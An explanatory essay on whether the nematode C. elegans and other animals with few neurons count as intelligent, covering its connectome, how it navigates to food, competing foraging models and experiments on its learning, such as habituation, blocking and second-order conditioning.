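# Whether the nematode worm and other animals with few neurons are intelligent, and what that means for defining intelligence

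## The worm, its nervous system and the words in dispute

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about one millimetre long. Nearly all adults are hermaphrodites, which produce both eggs and sperm, and each hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. The worm uses these neurons to find food, learn from experience and choose between options. Biologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether these abilities amount to intelligence.

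They disagree mainly about what "intelligence" means, and only a little about what the worm does. A definition broad enough to include the worm may also include a bacterium, perhaps even a thermostat, while a strict one may exclude the worm only because it is so unlike a human being. The worm is a good test case because biologists have studied its few neurons closely, often one cell at a time, and people arguing about its abilities can draw on that work.

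The worm prefers damp, rotting plant matter, such as in compost heaps and orchards, according to *The nutritional requirements of Caenorhabditis elegans*. Collectors rarely find it in plain soil, though it is often called a soil nematode. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* (Frézal and Félix, 2015) describes a boom-and-bust life, in which the worm feeds on bacteria that bloom briefly in decomposing fruits and stems. When the food runs out, young larvae enter a dormant stage, the dauer, in which they can survive for months and ride to fresh food on slugs and snails. Otherwise a worm grows from egg to adult in three or four days and lives for two or three weeks. The worm therefore has to find short-lived patches of food and cope with whatever else is living in them. It meets few of these problems on a laboratory plate with an even lawn of bacteria, so laboratory work may well have missed some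 of what it can do.

### Neurons, synapses and neuromodulators

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Signals from the outside world or from other cells raise or lower its voltage, and it passes a signal on to other neurons or to a muscle. In large animals, neurons send sharp electrical pulses over long distances. Distances inside the worm are so short that most of its neurons can use smooth, graded changes in voltage instead.

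A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another cell. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that crosses a tiny gap and makes the receiving cell more or less active. The signal travels one way. At a gap junction, small channels join the insides of two cells, and current can usually flow through them in both directions.

WormAtlas' *Nervous System*, part of an online guide to the animal's anatomy, gives totals of about 6,400 chemical synapses, 900 gap junctions and 1,500 junctions between neurons and muscles. Totals vary with the reconstruction, and *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sasakura, Tsukada and colleagues, 2013) gives about 5,000 synapses and 600 gap junctions. Only about 75% of chemical synapses are in the same place from one worm to the next. The neurons themselves hardly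 vary, and each has a name and can be found in different worms.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) worked out the worm's connectome from electron micrographs of thin slices of the worm. Their paper, *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, is also known as "The Mind of a Worm". Their connectome was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal, as Emmons (2015) notes in *The beginning of connectomics*, and 26 years passed before better computers made new studies of the kind possible.

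Anatomists sort most of the 302 cells by their place in the wiring:

- Sensory neurons respond to the world or to the state of the body. At least 32 of them detect chemicals, which matter a great deal to an animal without eyes.
- Interneurons receive signals from neurons and send signals to other neurons. There are 81.
- Motor neurons make muscles contract or relax. There are 113.

The worm's response to touch shows how its neurons work together. When something brushes the front half of the body, touch-sensitive neurons excite the interneurons that drive backward crawling and inhibit those that drive forward crawling, so that the two commands do not conflict. The interneurons then act on motor neurons along the body, the muscles bend it in waves, and the worm backs away. A touch near the tail sends the worm forward.

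Much of the nervous system is less tidy than this. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) found that almost all the neurons do more than one job. Some sensory neurons, for instance, act directly on muscles. The average muscle cell in the body wall receives chemical signals from about ten neurons. Most interneurons pass information to roughly as many cells as they receive it from, so they don't funnel many senses into one command. One barely studied group of interneurons, which run along the belly, synapses directly onto 59% of all the neurons and reaches 98% of them in two steps. By Emmons' count, the functions of 26 of the 46 classes of interneuron remain largely unknown, even though the wiring diagram is complete.

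The connectome also leaves out much of what neuromodulators do. These substances change how neurons respond to their other inputs, often across many cells at once and for longer than a signal at a single synapse lasts. Serotonin and dopamine both do this in the worm. According to WormAtlas, food alters the worm's crawling, feeding, egg-laying and sense of smell, in many cases through serotonin. A starved worm that reaches food slows down and eats, and a worm in a place with little food holds back its eggs. The worm's behaviour changes after a meal even though its wiring stays the same. Sasakura and colleagues describe a case in which one pair of smell neurons appears to speed up another pair's recovery from an earlier exposure, although no known synapse links the two pairs. A released substance probably carries the signal. Anyone explaining the worm's behaviour from its connectome, or simulating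 the worm on a computer, has to include this chemistry.

### How few is 302?

Counts for other animals are less exact than the worm's. A reconstruction of one female fruit fly's brain from electron microscope images contains 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke down the tissue, counted the cell nuclei and got an average of 199,380. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 neurons for a worker honeybee's brain, while *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives the more familiar 960,000.

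The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five women's brains points to between 61 and 73 billion.

| Animal | Neurons | Compared with the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (whole nervous system) | 302 | 1 |
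| Fruit fly (brain) | about 139,000 to 199,000 | 460 to 660 times as many |
| Honeybee (brain) | about 810,000 to 960,000 | 2,700 to 3,200 times as many |
| Human (brain) | about 61 to 99 billion | 200 to 330 million times as many |

These ratios alone are weak evidence about intelligence. *Arthropod spatial cognition* also records that some wasps are no bigger than an amoeba and have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer. These wasps still fly, mate and search for hosts, a range of activities broadly similar to a honeybee's, with a small fraction of its neurons. Having few neurons presumably limits how much an animal can store and combine, but finding that limit requires testing the animal. A count of 302 is not low enough to rule out intelligence without testing.

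### Intelligence, cognition and consciousness

Writers on simple animals often slide between these three words, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Cognition covers the processes, such as perceiving and remembering, by which a system takes in, stores and acts on information. Researchers disagree about which organisms have it. Some biologists say that bacteria do, while some philosophers reserve the word for animals with internal states that represent things in the world and can be wrong about them.

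Definitions of intelligence differ, but most concern how well a system reaches its goals and over how wide a range of circumstances, especially new ones. A woman who drives home by her usual route while thinking about dinner is using cognition, because she perceives the road and remembers the turnings, but nobody would cite this as evidence that she is intelligent. If she found the road closed and worked out another way through streets she hardly knows, that would be better evidence. Someone can therefore accept that the worm has cognition, because it remembers a smell and acts on the memory, and still deny that it is intelligent.

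Consciousness here means having experiences at all. In *The Conscious Nematode*, Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) asked whether there is something it feels like to be the worm. They concluded that it meets some of the proposed criteria for consciousness, such as combining information from several senses, and perhaps meets others, but has not been tested for selective attention. Knowing whether the worm is conscious would not settle whether it is intelligent. An animal could feel hunger and be able to do almost nothing about it, while a chess program can beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything.

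The same learning experiments can bear on both intelligence and consciousness, because several theorists treat certain kinds of learning as a sign of consciousness. But an experiment can show that an animal learns without showing that it is conscious.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out a rule for studying animal behaviour, now called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, an observer should not attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one explains it.

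The standard example is Morgan's own fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn the trick from the beginning. Tony used to push his head through the railings in one place after another, happened one day to lift the latch, and over the following weeks gradually dropped the movements that did not work. Trial and error with a lucky accident explained the trick, so Morgan had no reason to add an understanding of latches. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that Tony had such an understanding. If Tony had gone on to open an unfamiliar latch at the first attempt, trial and error on the old one would have been a much poorer explanation.

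The worm backs away when it is touched on the head. A short chain of neurons accounts for this retreat without any recognition of an obstacle. Anyone who claims that more is involved needs evidence of behaviour that the chain cannot produce.

Morgan's canon ranks one psychological process against another, such as trial and error against understanding. Both need a physical mechanism, so the canon gives no reason to deny an ability just because its mechanism is known. People misuse it when they argue that the worm's learning is only chemistry because scientists have traced it to particular cells and molecules. A complete record of Tony's brain cells at the gate would have explained how he learned the trick, not shown that he had failed to learn it. In the same way, an exact account of how people's neurons do arithmetic would not show that people can't do it.

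An ability still counts as an ability when its mechanism is known. Otherwise the worm would lose its abilities as research advanced, while a little-studied worm that behaved identically would keep them. The mistake is especially tempting with the worm because so much is known about it. Knowing the mechanism can, however, help to show which process is at work and how far the behaviour is likely to carry over when conditions change.

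An observer who always explains behavior by the lowest process that could produce it will never overrate an animal but will sometimes underrate one. Morgan saw this danger and added in a later edition that the rule does not exclude a higher process if independent evidence already shows that the animal has it.

### The possible answers

Four positions on the worm are worth taking seriously.

- The worm is intelligent to a small degree, because it reaches its goals under changing conditions and intelligence has no minimum. This is the liberal view, on which almost every adaptive system has some.
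- The worm is cognitive but not intelligent: it takes in, stores and uses information, but its behaviour is too narrow to cross the threshold of general and flexible behaviour that the conservative view requires.
- The worm is neither, because what it does amounts to a set of inherited reactions that experience can adjust only slightly, and both words should be kept for something more.
- The question has no single answer, because it depends on the purpose of the definition. A biologist tracing how minds evolved may need a word that covers the worm, and an engineer comparing computer programs may have no use for one.

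## How the worm finds its way to food

The worm finds food mainly by chemotaxis, which is movement guided by changes in the concentration of a chemical. Bacteria give off smells and soluble substances that grow stronger towards their source. To follow them, the worm has to move and compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. It cannot compare one side of its head with the other because ASEL and ASER, its two main salt-sensing neurons, are too close together for the difference between them to indicate a direction, as *A computational model of internal representations of chemical gradients in environments* points out.

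### From a smell to a turn

Suppose a worm is crawling away from a source of butanone, an odour that attracts it.

1. The smell fades, and the sensory neuron AWC becomes more active. AWC responds to the loss of butanone, so it is quieter while the smell is getting stronger.
2. AWC passes the signal to several interneurons. Among them, AIB promotes reversals, AIY promotes forward movement and steering, and chemotaxis suffers without AIZ.
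3. These interneurons influence the ones that command crawling. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists AVA, AVD and AVE for backward movement, and AVB and PVC for forward movement.
4. Motor neurons carry out the command. The worm backs up for a few seconds, bends its head sharply and sets off in a new direction.

The worm turns less often when the smell of food is getting stronger and more often when it is getting weaker. This difference alone carries it towards the source. Biologists call the strategy a biased random walk. The turns often come in quick succession, and a bout of them is called a pirouette.

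The worm also steers. Its head swings from side to side as it crawls, and it gradually curves toward the side where the concentration is higher. Unlike pirouettes, which depend on how the concentration changes along the worm's path, steering depends on how it changes across the path.

Real worms don't seem to use separate sensory neurons for steering towards salt and for pirouettes. According to *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior*, a well-fed worm needs input to the sensory neuron ASER for both strategies, and that input is enough to produce both. In the computer model in *Plasticity in gustatory and nociceptive neurons controls decision making in C. elegans*, by contrast, ASEL controls steering and ASER controls pirouettes, and cutting either link badly impairs chemotaxis.

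### A worked example of drift

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far the biased random walk can take an animal. Suppose a worm can move only along a line, either up the gradient towards the food or down it, at 0.15 mm/s. After every turn, it is equally likely to head in either direction. It keeps going for 60 seconds if it is heading up the gradient, but for only 20 seconds if it is heading down.

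An average pair of runs has one in each direction. The worm covers 9 mm towards the food in the first and 3 mm away from it in the second, a net gain of 6 mm in 80 seconds. Its average drift is 0.075 mm/s towards the source, half its crawling speed. In general,

drift = speed × (time up − time down) / (time up + time down)

so only the ratio of the two times matters. Runs of 6 and 2 seconds would give the same drift, and runs of equal length would give none. A real worm would do worse than this, because it also wanders sideways and loses time while turning.

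At that rate the imaginary worm would reach food 45 mm away in about ten minutes. If it overshot the food, the concentration would start to fall and the worm would soon turn, so it would stay nearby. To follow this rule, the worm only has to detect whether the concentration is rising or falling and change how soon it turns in response. It needs no map of its surroundings or planned route, although an observer might think it knew where the food was.

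### A bacterium does this without neurons

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by almost the same rule. It swims in a fairly straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a roughly random direction. Receptor proteins on its surface detect a chemical that attracts it, and a chain of reactions inside the cell makes a tumble less likely while the concentration is rising. The cell also adapts to the current concentration, so it stays sensitive to small changes. Its memory, held in chemical changes to the receptors, goes back a few seconds at most.

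So climbing a gradient is poor evidence that an animal's neurons do anything a single cell can't, and a definition of intelligence based on it would have to include *E. coli* too.

The worm's neurons let it steer in a way *E. coli* cannot, by sensing the two sides of its path in turn and bending towards the better one. They also make the search more efficient. Alon Zaslaver's group at the Hebrew University reported in *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* that two sensory neurons guide the search together. Luntz (2018) writes in *Brainless Worms Find Food With Calculus Using Just Two Neurons* that one neuron drives the worm on according to the amount of scent, while the other responds to how fast the scent is changing and prompts corrections. In simulations this arrangement always beat a plain biased random walk. Worms that lacked either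 neuron still found food, but by less direct routes.

The word "calculus" in that headline shows how easily a description can exaggerate an ability. A neuron that responds to a rate of change does calculus only in the sense that a car's speedometer does.

Neurons also let the worm change which direction it prefers. Worms raised at a salt concentration of 50 millimolar (mM) climb a gradient that runs from 0 to 50 mM, but go down one that runs from 50 to 100 mM. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how the odour 1-octanol activates both the AWC neurons, which draw the worm in, and the ASH neurons, which drive it away. Weak octanol attracts worms, strong octanol repels them, and at intermediate strengths they show little preference. Bacteria can also combine attraction with repulsion, so this balancing does not in itself require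 neurons, but the worm's neurons give it more signals to combine and more movements to choose from.

### Switching between steering and turning

Observers noticed long ago that the worm's turns come in clusters, a pattern the biased random walk leaves out. In *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025) asked whether each turn depends only on what the worm has just sensed or also on an internal state that lasts several seconds. They combined more than a hundred hours of new and earlier recordings of worms crawling in gradients of salt and butanone.

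If a worm were equally likely to turn at every moment, the lengths of the gaps between turns would follow a single exponential curve, with short gaps common and longer ones steadily rarer. A single curve fitted the data very badly, but a sum of two fitted closely. This was a first clue that the worm may have spells of frequent turning and spells of hardly any.

Chen and colleagues then built a statistical model with two states. In the steering state the worm moves faster, rarely makes a sharp turn and curves towards the better side. In the turning state it moves more slowly and turns sharply and often. An average spell of steering lasts 8.1 seconds and an average spell of turning 4.6 seconds, with about two reversals. The probability of going from state *i* to state *j* at the next moment is proportional to

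exp(*K*<sub>ij</sub> · *C* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)

where *C* is the recent history of concentrations, *K*<sub>ij</sub> is a set of weights on that history, and *b*<sub>i</sub> sets how readily the worm switches when the concentration has no influence. Chen and colleagues estimated the weights from the tracks. A falling concentration makes the worm more likely to start turning, as in the ordinary biased random walk. A rising one makes it more likely to stop turning and go back to steering.

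The second of these effects solves the old puzzle of why worms tend to come out of a pirouette facing the right way, although nobody thought they could keep track of their heading while they turned. In the data, 62% of exits from the turning state pointed up the gradient, compared with 53% of single turns. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every turn is random, so half of them leave the worm facing up the gradient. After each turn, the worm stops turning 60% of the time if it faces up and 40% of the time if it faces down. Then 60% of its exits will point up the gradient, even though it never aimed a turn.

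Chen and colleagues tested the model on tracks they had not used to fit it. Two states predicted these tracks far better than one, and adding a third or fourth helped little. A two-state version that switched regardless of concentration did about as badly as a version with no states, so the improvement depended on linking switching to smell. They also used light to activate AWC in crawling worms that carried a light-sensitive protein in that neuron. The worms became more likely to enter the turning state, as they would if they had lost the smell of butanone. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because the experimenters caused the switch.

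The switch itself was harder to find. Disabling the neurons AIB, AIY or AIZ changed how fast worms crawled and how often they turned, but concentration still affected switching in much the same way. The switch may lie deeper in the network or be spread across several neurons.

To test how much switching between states helps, Chen and colleagues simulated worms whose movements in each state matched those of real ones, and gave them a random rule for switching. A reinforcement learning program then adjusted the rule by trial and error, mainly rewarding closeness to the source. It could change only two numbers: how strongly a change in concentration affected switching, and how likely each state was when the concentration stayed the same. The simulated worms did very poorly at first but learned to reach the source. Others that made the same movements but switched regardless of smell failed to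 reach it consistently, and worms confined to one state also did worse. Chen and colleagues compared the worms by the share of tracks that ended near the source, and did not give a single figure for the gain. In live worms, switching continued whichever neurons they disabled, so they could not measure what a live worm loses without it.

### Does the worm aim its turns?

Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that real worms' turns are not quite random, unlike those in the invented example. They filmed worms heading towards butanone or away from octanol, with 20 to 100 worms on each plate. They then paired each worm's heading before a turn with the angle of another turn from the same film. If worms turned at random, the real and shuffled turns would improve their headings equally often, but the real turns did so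 more often. Worms that were further off course made larger turns, and worms turned to the correct side slightly more often than chance.

Kramer and colleagues also recorded the activity of about 100 identified neurons per animal in 32 moving worms. One type of neuron, SAA, responded differently depending on which side of the head met the octanol. Its activity while the worm was backing up helped predict which way the worm would turn. Worms without SAA neurons began their forward runs in apparently random directions. The turns also depended on tyramine, a neuromodulator released by the neuron RIM. Worms that could not make tyramine timed their turns poorly and did not match the size of a turn to the size of the error.

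These results can be reconciled with those of Chen and colleagues. A 53% success rate for single turns is consistent with worms aiming slightly, and Chen and colleagues made no claim about whether worms can aim an isolated turn. Kramer and colleagues also found that a worm was more likely to reverse again after a turn that left it facing a poor direction. The worm probably aims each turn slightly and keeps turning until it faces a good direction.

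The worm may aim its turn using a trace of which side the smell was on, which lasts through a reversal of a few seconds and biases the turn that follows. Kramer and colleagues also leave open a simpler possibility, that the worm keeps sensing the gradient while it turns and stops at the right moment. In both accounts the worm does more than the drift rule requires, but neither account needs a map or a plan beyond the next turn. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* went further than the experiments support when it described the worms as "intentional" and reprinted a press release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which they "seemed to know what they were doing".

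### Local and global search

When a worm loses its food and has no scent gradient to follow, it turns often at first and stays in a small area, which is called local search. After about 15 minutes it turns much less and travels further, which is called global search. This is sensible because food often lies near other food, and a worm that finds none nearby should eventually leave. Researchers disagree about what the worm has to compute to search this way.

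Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee (2014), in *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans*, proposed that the worm moves so as to learn as much as possible about where the food is. They used a model called infotaxis, in which the searcher starts with a belief about where food is likely to be. They assumed a bell-shaped distribution centred on one spot, and gave the searcher near-certainty that the food was somewhere in the surrounding area. At each step the model works out how much every possible move would be expected to reduce uncertainty, and takes the best one. Finding no smell also counts as information, because it makes nearby food less likely. If *p* is the probability that the food is in the area, then after each step without a smell

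new *p* = old *p* × P(no smell, if food is in the area) / P(no smell)

The simulated searcher circles the likely spot in a widening spiral and then abruptly heads straight for the edge. Evidence that builds up smoothly can produce what looks like a sudden change of mind. In the model, the initial probability that the food is elsewhere is about 10<sup>−100</sup>. Suppose, for illustration, that each step without a smell doubles the odds that it is elsewhere. Those odds stay below one in a hundred for some 325 steps, then go from 99 to 1 against to 99 to 1 in favor in about 13 more.

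Calhoun and colleagues moved worms from a patch of bacteria to a bare plate and filmed them for half an hour. They fitted the model to how far the worms had travelled by the end of local search by adjusting three numbers: the width of the initial belief, how far odour spreads, and how close to certain the searcher is at the start. With the same values, the model also matched how long the worms searched locally. A statistical test found no significant difference between predicted and observed durations (p = 0.45), so the data are compatible with the model but do not prove it right.

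They had two further arguments against a simpler explanation, in which the worm reacts to the sudden loss of smell and then gets used to its absence. First, slow adaptation could explain the long local search but not its abrupt end, and individual worms seemed to switch within a few minutes. Second, they tested worms from patches of the same size with different densities of bacteria. A reaction to lost smell should be weaker after sparse bacteria, but the worms turned about as often whatever the density.

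The full model updates a probability for every square of a 128-by-128 grid, which nobody supposes the worm's 302 neurons do. Calhoun and colleagues showed that a process that needs much less computation gives nearly the same result. A single quantity drifts upwards with some random noise, and the worm leaves when that quantity reaches a threshold. They suggested that three neurons could be enough for this: one to detect the loss of food, one whose voltage tracks the time since then, and one to adjust the rate.

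Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, questioned whether worms really switch from local to global search. They reanalysed an earlier team's recordings of 1,631 worms, each followed for 45 minutes after leaving food. That team had judged by eye that about half the worms made a single clear switch. When Margolis and Gordus measured how sharply each worm's turning rate changed, the values ran continuously from sharp to gradual, with no separate group of worms that made a decision.

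Their own model makes two assumptions: turns happen at random, and the average rate of turning declines smoothly as some internal signal left over from feeding fades. The rate *t* minutes after the worm loses its food is

rate = 1.49 × e<sup>−0.11*t*</sup> + 0.19 turns per minute

The turning rate is about 1.7 turns a minute at the start, 0.7 after ten minutes and 0.2 after forty. Margolis and Gordus fitted these three numbers to the average of all the worms. They then simulated 1,631 worms, drawing each one's starting rate from those of the real worms.

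Many of the simulated worms seemed to switch abruptly, although the model has no switch between behaviors. A worm's turns can bunch together by chance, and a long gap afterward can look like a decision to leave. Coin tosses bunch in the same way: twenty tosses of a fair coin will contain a run of at least four heads or four tails about 75% of the time. The simulated worms showed much the same spread of sharp and gradual changes as the real ones, although the real changes tended to come slightly earlier. Margolis and Gordus point out that 10 to 15 worms shared each plate and may have reacted to one another's chemical trails.

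They also tried a version in which each worm switches once, at a random time, from the high rate to the low one. It reproduced the average just as well, but it fit the individual data significantly worse and produced two distinct groups of worms, which the real worms did not form.

### Which explanation is better?

Margolis and Gordus have badly weakened a central argument for infotaxis, that the worm's behaviour changes abruptly. Calhoun and colleagues had measured the sharpness of the change with a method that assumes two states and estimates which one the worm is in. Such a method can easily find a switch in a track where the underlying rate only declined gradually. But Margolis and Gordus did not run the infotaxis model on their 1,631 worms. They rejected a switch that can happen at any moment, whereas the switch in infotaxis happens when enough evidence has built up. Their results show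 that the worm's behaviour does not require infotaxis, but not that infotaxis is wrong.

Calhoun and colleagues found that food density made no difference to the number of turns, but in the recordings that Margolis and Gordus used, worms from denser food initially turned more often. The second result fits a fading signal that starts stronger after denser food. Infotaxis predicts a longer local search after a wider patch of food, while the fading-signal model makes no prediction about patch width because it leaves out how feeding builds up the signal. An experiment that varied patch width while holding density constant would help, but a longer search after wide patches would not settle which model is right. It would show that the worm's memory of food reflects patch size. A signal that faded more slowly after a wide patch could produce the same result without calculating any probabilities.

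Both models give the worm a memory of food. In the second, the memory is a signal that loses half its strength in about six minutes at the fitted rate, or about ten at the slower rate Margolis and Gordus use in their discussion. They link this signal to two neurons, AIA and ADE, which suppress turning. Sensory signals inhibit these neurons at first, and the inhibition weakens over tens of minutes. If evolution has matched the signal's rate of fading to the usual spacing of food, the worm may search nearly as well as an ideal calculator would.

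A model of ideal search can therefore describe how well the worm performs without describing what happens inside it. Terms such as "prior belief" and "decision to leave" are part of the model, and a good fit does not justify applying them to the animal. By Morgan's canon, the fading signal is the better explanation here. The way to apply the canon is to simulate the simpler process and check whether the seemingly intelligent pattern still appears, as Margolis and Gordus did. The states that Chen and colleagues described have passed a test of this kind, since models without them predicted the worms' tracks less well.

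Such tests can also show that the worm is more capable than it seemed. Researchers had long assumed that its individual turns were random, which was the simpler view, until Kramer and colleagues showed, by shuffling the turns, that the worm was aiming them.

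## What the worm can and cannot learn

In 2004 Catharine Rankin, a psychologist who studies learning in the worm, wrote that researchers had found behaviour that changes with experience wherever they had looked for it, and that it might be better to ask what a worm cannot learn. Her account conflicts with the philosopher Michael Tye's later description of the worm as "a simple stimulus-response system without any flexibility in its behavior". Tye had argued in a 2016 book that bees and crabs are conscious, but he told an interviewer that he thought it unlikely for the worm.

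Rankin's view was once surprising. When biologists published the first map of the worm's nervous system, few people believed that such an animal could learn, according to *Nematode mind* (Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues, 2025).

Tye was talking about consciousness, but his reason is a claim about behaviour, and it could be wrong even if his conclusion is right. An animal with no flexibility would always respond to a given stimulus in the same way, whatever had happened to it before.

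### Getting used to a tap

A worm backs away when someone taps the side of its dish, but it responds less and less if the taps continue. Rankin and Dubnau (2007) define this process, called habituation, as a decrease in response after repeated or prolonged stimulation. Tiredness could produce the same decline, but a different, strong stimulus can immediately restore a habituated worm's response, which would not happen if its muscles were exhausted.

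Habituation involves only one stimulus, so psychologists usually class it as non-associative. But Rankin found in 2000 that the worm's habituation is partly associative. According to the encyclopaedia entry *C. Elegans*, she habituated worms to thirty taps and tested them an hour later. Some of the worms were trained in the presence of sodium acetate, a salt they can taste. These worms remembered their training better on a salty plate than on a plain one. The advantage disappeared if they spent the hour before the test on salt without any taps.

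The worms had apparently linked the taste of the salt with the taps, and the link weakened when the taste came without the taps. If the salt had simply made the worms sluggish, an extra hour of it should not have removed the effect.

Some biologists also report habituation in single cells, so a declining response is poor evidence of anything that needs neurons. Learning about two stimuli at once is a harder test.

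### From attraction to avoidance

In 2011 Amano and Maruyama (*Aversive olfactory learning and associative long-term memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*) trained worms by soaking them in a solution of 1-propanol, whose smell attracts them, and hydrochloric acid at pH 4.0, which they avoid. Afterwards the worms either ignored 1-propanol or crawled away from it. Learning peaked after five rounds of training, according to *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*.

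Most experiments on the worm pair a smell with hunger instead of acid. Hunger is easy to arrange, but it changes the whole animal, and *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* points out that a lack of food is not quite the same as a painful event. Acid acts mainly on one pair of neurons, so experiments with it show more clearly what the worm is learning about.

A worm might lose interest in a smell for reasons other than learning. The acid could have injured it, or long exposure to the smell could have weakened its response. Cohen and Rabinowitch (2024), in *Resolving transitions between distinct phases of memory consolidation at high resolution*, distinguished between these explanations in a similar experiment. They put some worms in acid together with diacetyl, a buttery odour that attracts them, for 15 minutes, and others in acid alone or diacetyl alone. Diacetyl alone reduced the worms'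 interest a little, but this effect had vanished within an hour. The combination reduced it much more, and the change was still there after four hours.

Two further results make a general loss of smell or health an unlikely explanation. *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses* reports that worms that learned to ignore butanone after hours without food in its presence were still attracted to diacetyl and benzaldehyde. Training also works in the opposite direction. In *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Nishijima and Maruyama (2017) paired 1-nonanol, which worms avoid, with potassium chloride, which attracts them, and the worms learned to associate the two, which an injury would be unlikely to cause.

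Worms also remember longer when their training includes breaks. Sasakura and colleagues note that after repeated rounds of 1-propanol and acid, worms remembered for three hours if the rounds ran without a break and for 24 hours if there were breaks between them. Mutants with a faulty version of CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on, lost only the long-lasting memory. The worm therefore has at least two kinds of memory with partly different chemistry.

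Taken literally, Tye's description is false. Two worms with the same genes, on the same kind of plate, can respond differently to the same smell, one approaching and the other leaving, because of their earlier experiences. Somebody who shares his view could still make the weaker claim that experience only strengthens or weakens the worm's inborn reactions, but the more demanding forms of learning count against it.

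### Context and blocking

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock. He then gave them the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. The rats learned little about the light, although it had come just before the shock every time. In this effect, called blocking, a cue that already predicts an event keeps an animal from learning much about a second cue that adds no information.

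Blocking matters because it seems to show that an animal learns from surprise, and that two events coming together is not enough. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (maximum strength − combined strength of all cues present)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the maximum strength is 1. If a starving worm meets a new smell alone, the smell gains 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 in strength in one session. Now suppose the worm has already had a session with a salt, giving the salt a strength of 0.5. If the worm then meets the salt and the new smell together while starving, the smell gains only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the salt were already at full strength, the smell would gain nothing.

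Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans*, ran almost this experiment. They starved worms for an hour in the presence of ammonium chloride, a salt that normally attracts them, and for a second hour with both the salt and benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. Control worms starved for just as long but met only benzaldehyde, in the second hour. The worms then had an hour to choose between a spot of benzaldehyde and a spot of plain alcohol. Merritt and colleagues scored each plate with the usual chemotaxis index:

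index = (worms at the smell − worms at the opposite spot) / all worms on the plate

A score of +1 means that every worm approached the smell, and −1 that every worm avoided it.

The control worms avoided benzaldehyde. Worms that had already learned about the salt avoided benzaldehyde significantly less (12 plates in each group, p = 3.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>). When benzaldehyde came first, the worms learned less about the salt. The effect therefore depended on which cue came first, not on the particular chemicals.

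The same experiments revealed a second effect that resembled blocking. Worms trained with salt and benzaldehyde together, with no earlier salt training, also seemed to learn poorly about benzaldehyde when the test plate had no salt. When Merritt and colleagues added salt to the plate, these worms showed full learning. They had learned about benzaldehyde but used that learning only in the setting where they acquired it. Worms with earlier salt training still showed poor learning when salt was added, so blocking is different from this effect of context.

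Blocking in the worm was only partial, whereas in rodents it is often complete. Rescorla and Wagner's formula can account for this, because it also predicts partial blocking when the first cue is only half learned. The results from mutants are harder to reconcile with the formula. Worms with a defective *hen-1* gene showed no sign of having learned about the salt, yet the salt still blocked learning about benzaldehyde. And in normal blocked worms, a protein called EGL-4 had moved into the nucleus of the AWC neuron, a step that is necessary and sufficient for learning about benzaldehyde, so the memory had apparently formed but something stopped the worm from using it.

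Merritt and colleagues conclude that blocking in the worm is a failure to retrieve a memory. They suggest that the mutants form a memory of the salt but cannot act on it. A simpler possibility is that two hours in the salt interfere with the response to benzaldehyde, whether or not the worm has learned that the salt predicts starvation. Worms that spent the first hour in salt with plenty of food would make a useful comparison, since they would have no reason to associate the salt with starvation. In either case, the worm's blocking looks like Kamin's but may not come from comparing what it expected with what happened, the process that made blocking interesting.

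The size of an animal's nervous system is a bad guide to whether it shows blocking. Merritt and colleagues note that honeybees and several slugs show it, while fruit flies apparently do not, and that one group of researchers failed to reproduce it in rodents in 15 attempts.

### Learning from a learned signal

A dog that has learned that a bell means food may start reacting to a light that has been paired only with the bell, coming just before it, and never with food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. The light's value to the dog comes entirely from its association with the bell.

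Cohen and Rabinowitch were the first to report second-order conditioning in the worm. They paired diacetyl, an attractive smell, with acid, and then paired isoamyl alcohol, another attractive smell, with diacetyl but no acid. The worms then approached isoamyl alcohol less than control worms did. Each control group had missed one part of the procedure. The most informative group was exposed to diacetyl without acid in the first stage and to both smells in the second, and these worms did not become less attracted to isoamyl alcohol. So the mixture of smells was not off-putting in itself, and the worms' brief loss of interest in diacetyl after mere exposure did not carry over to the other smell.

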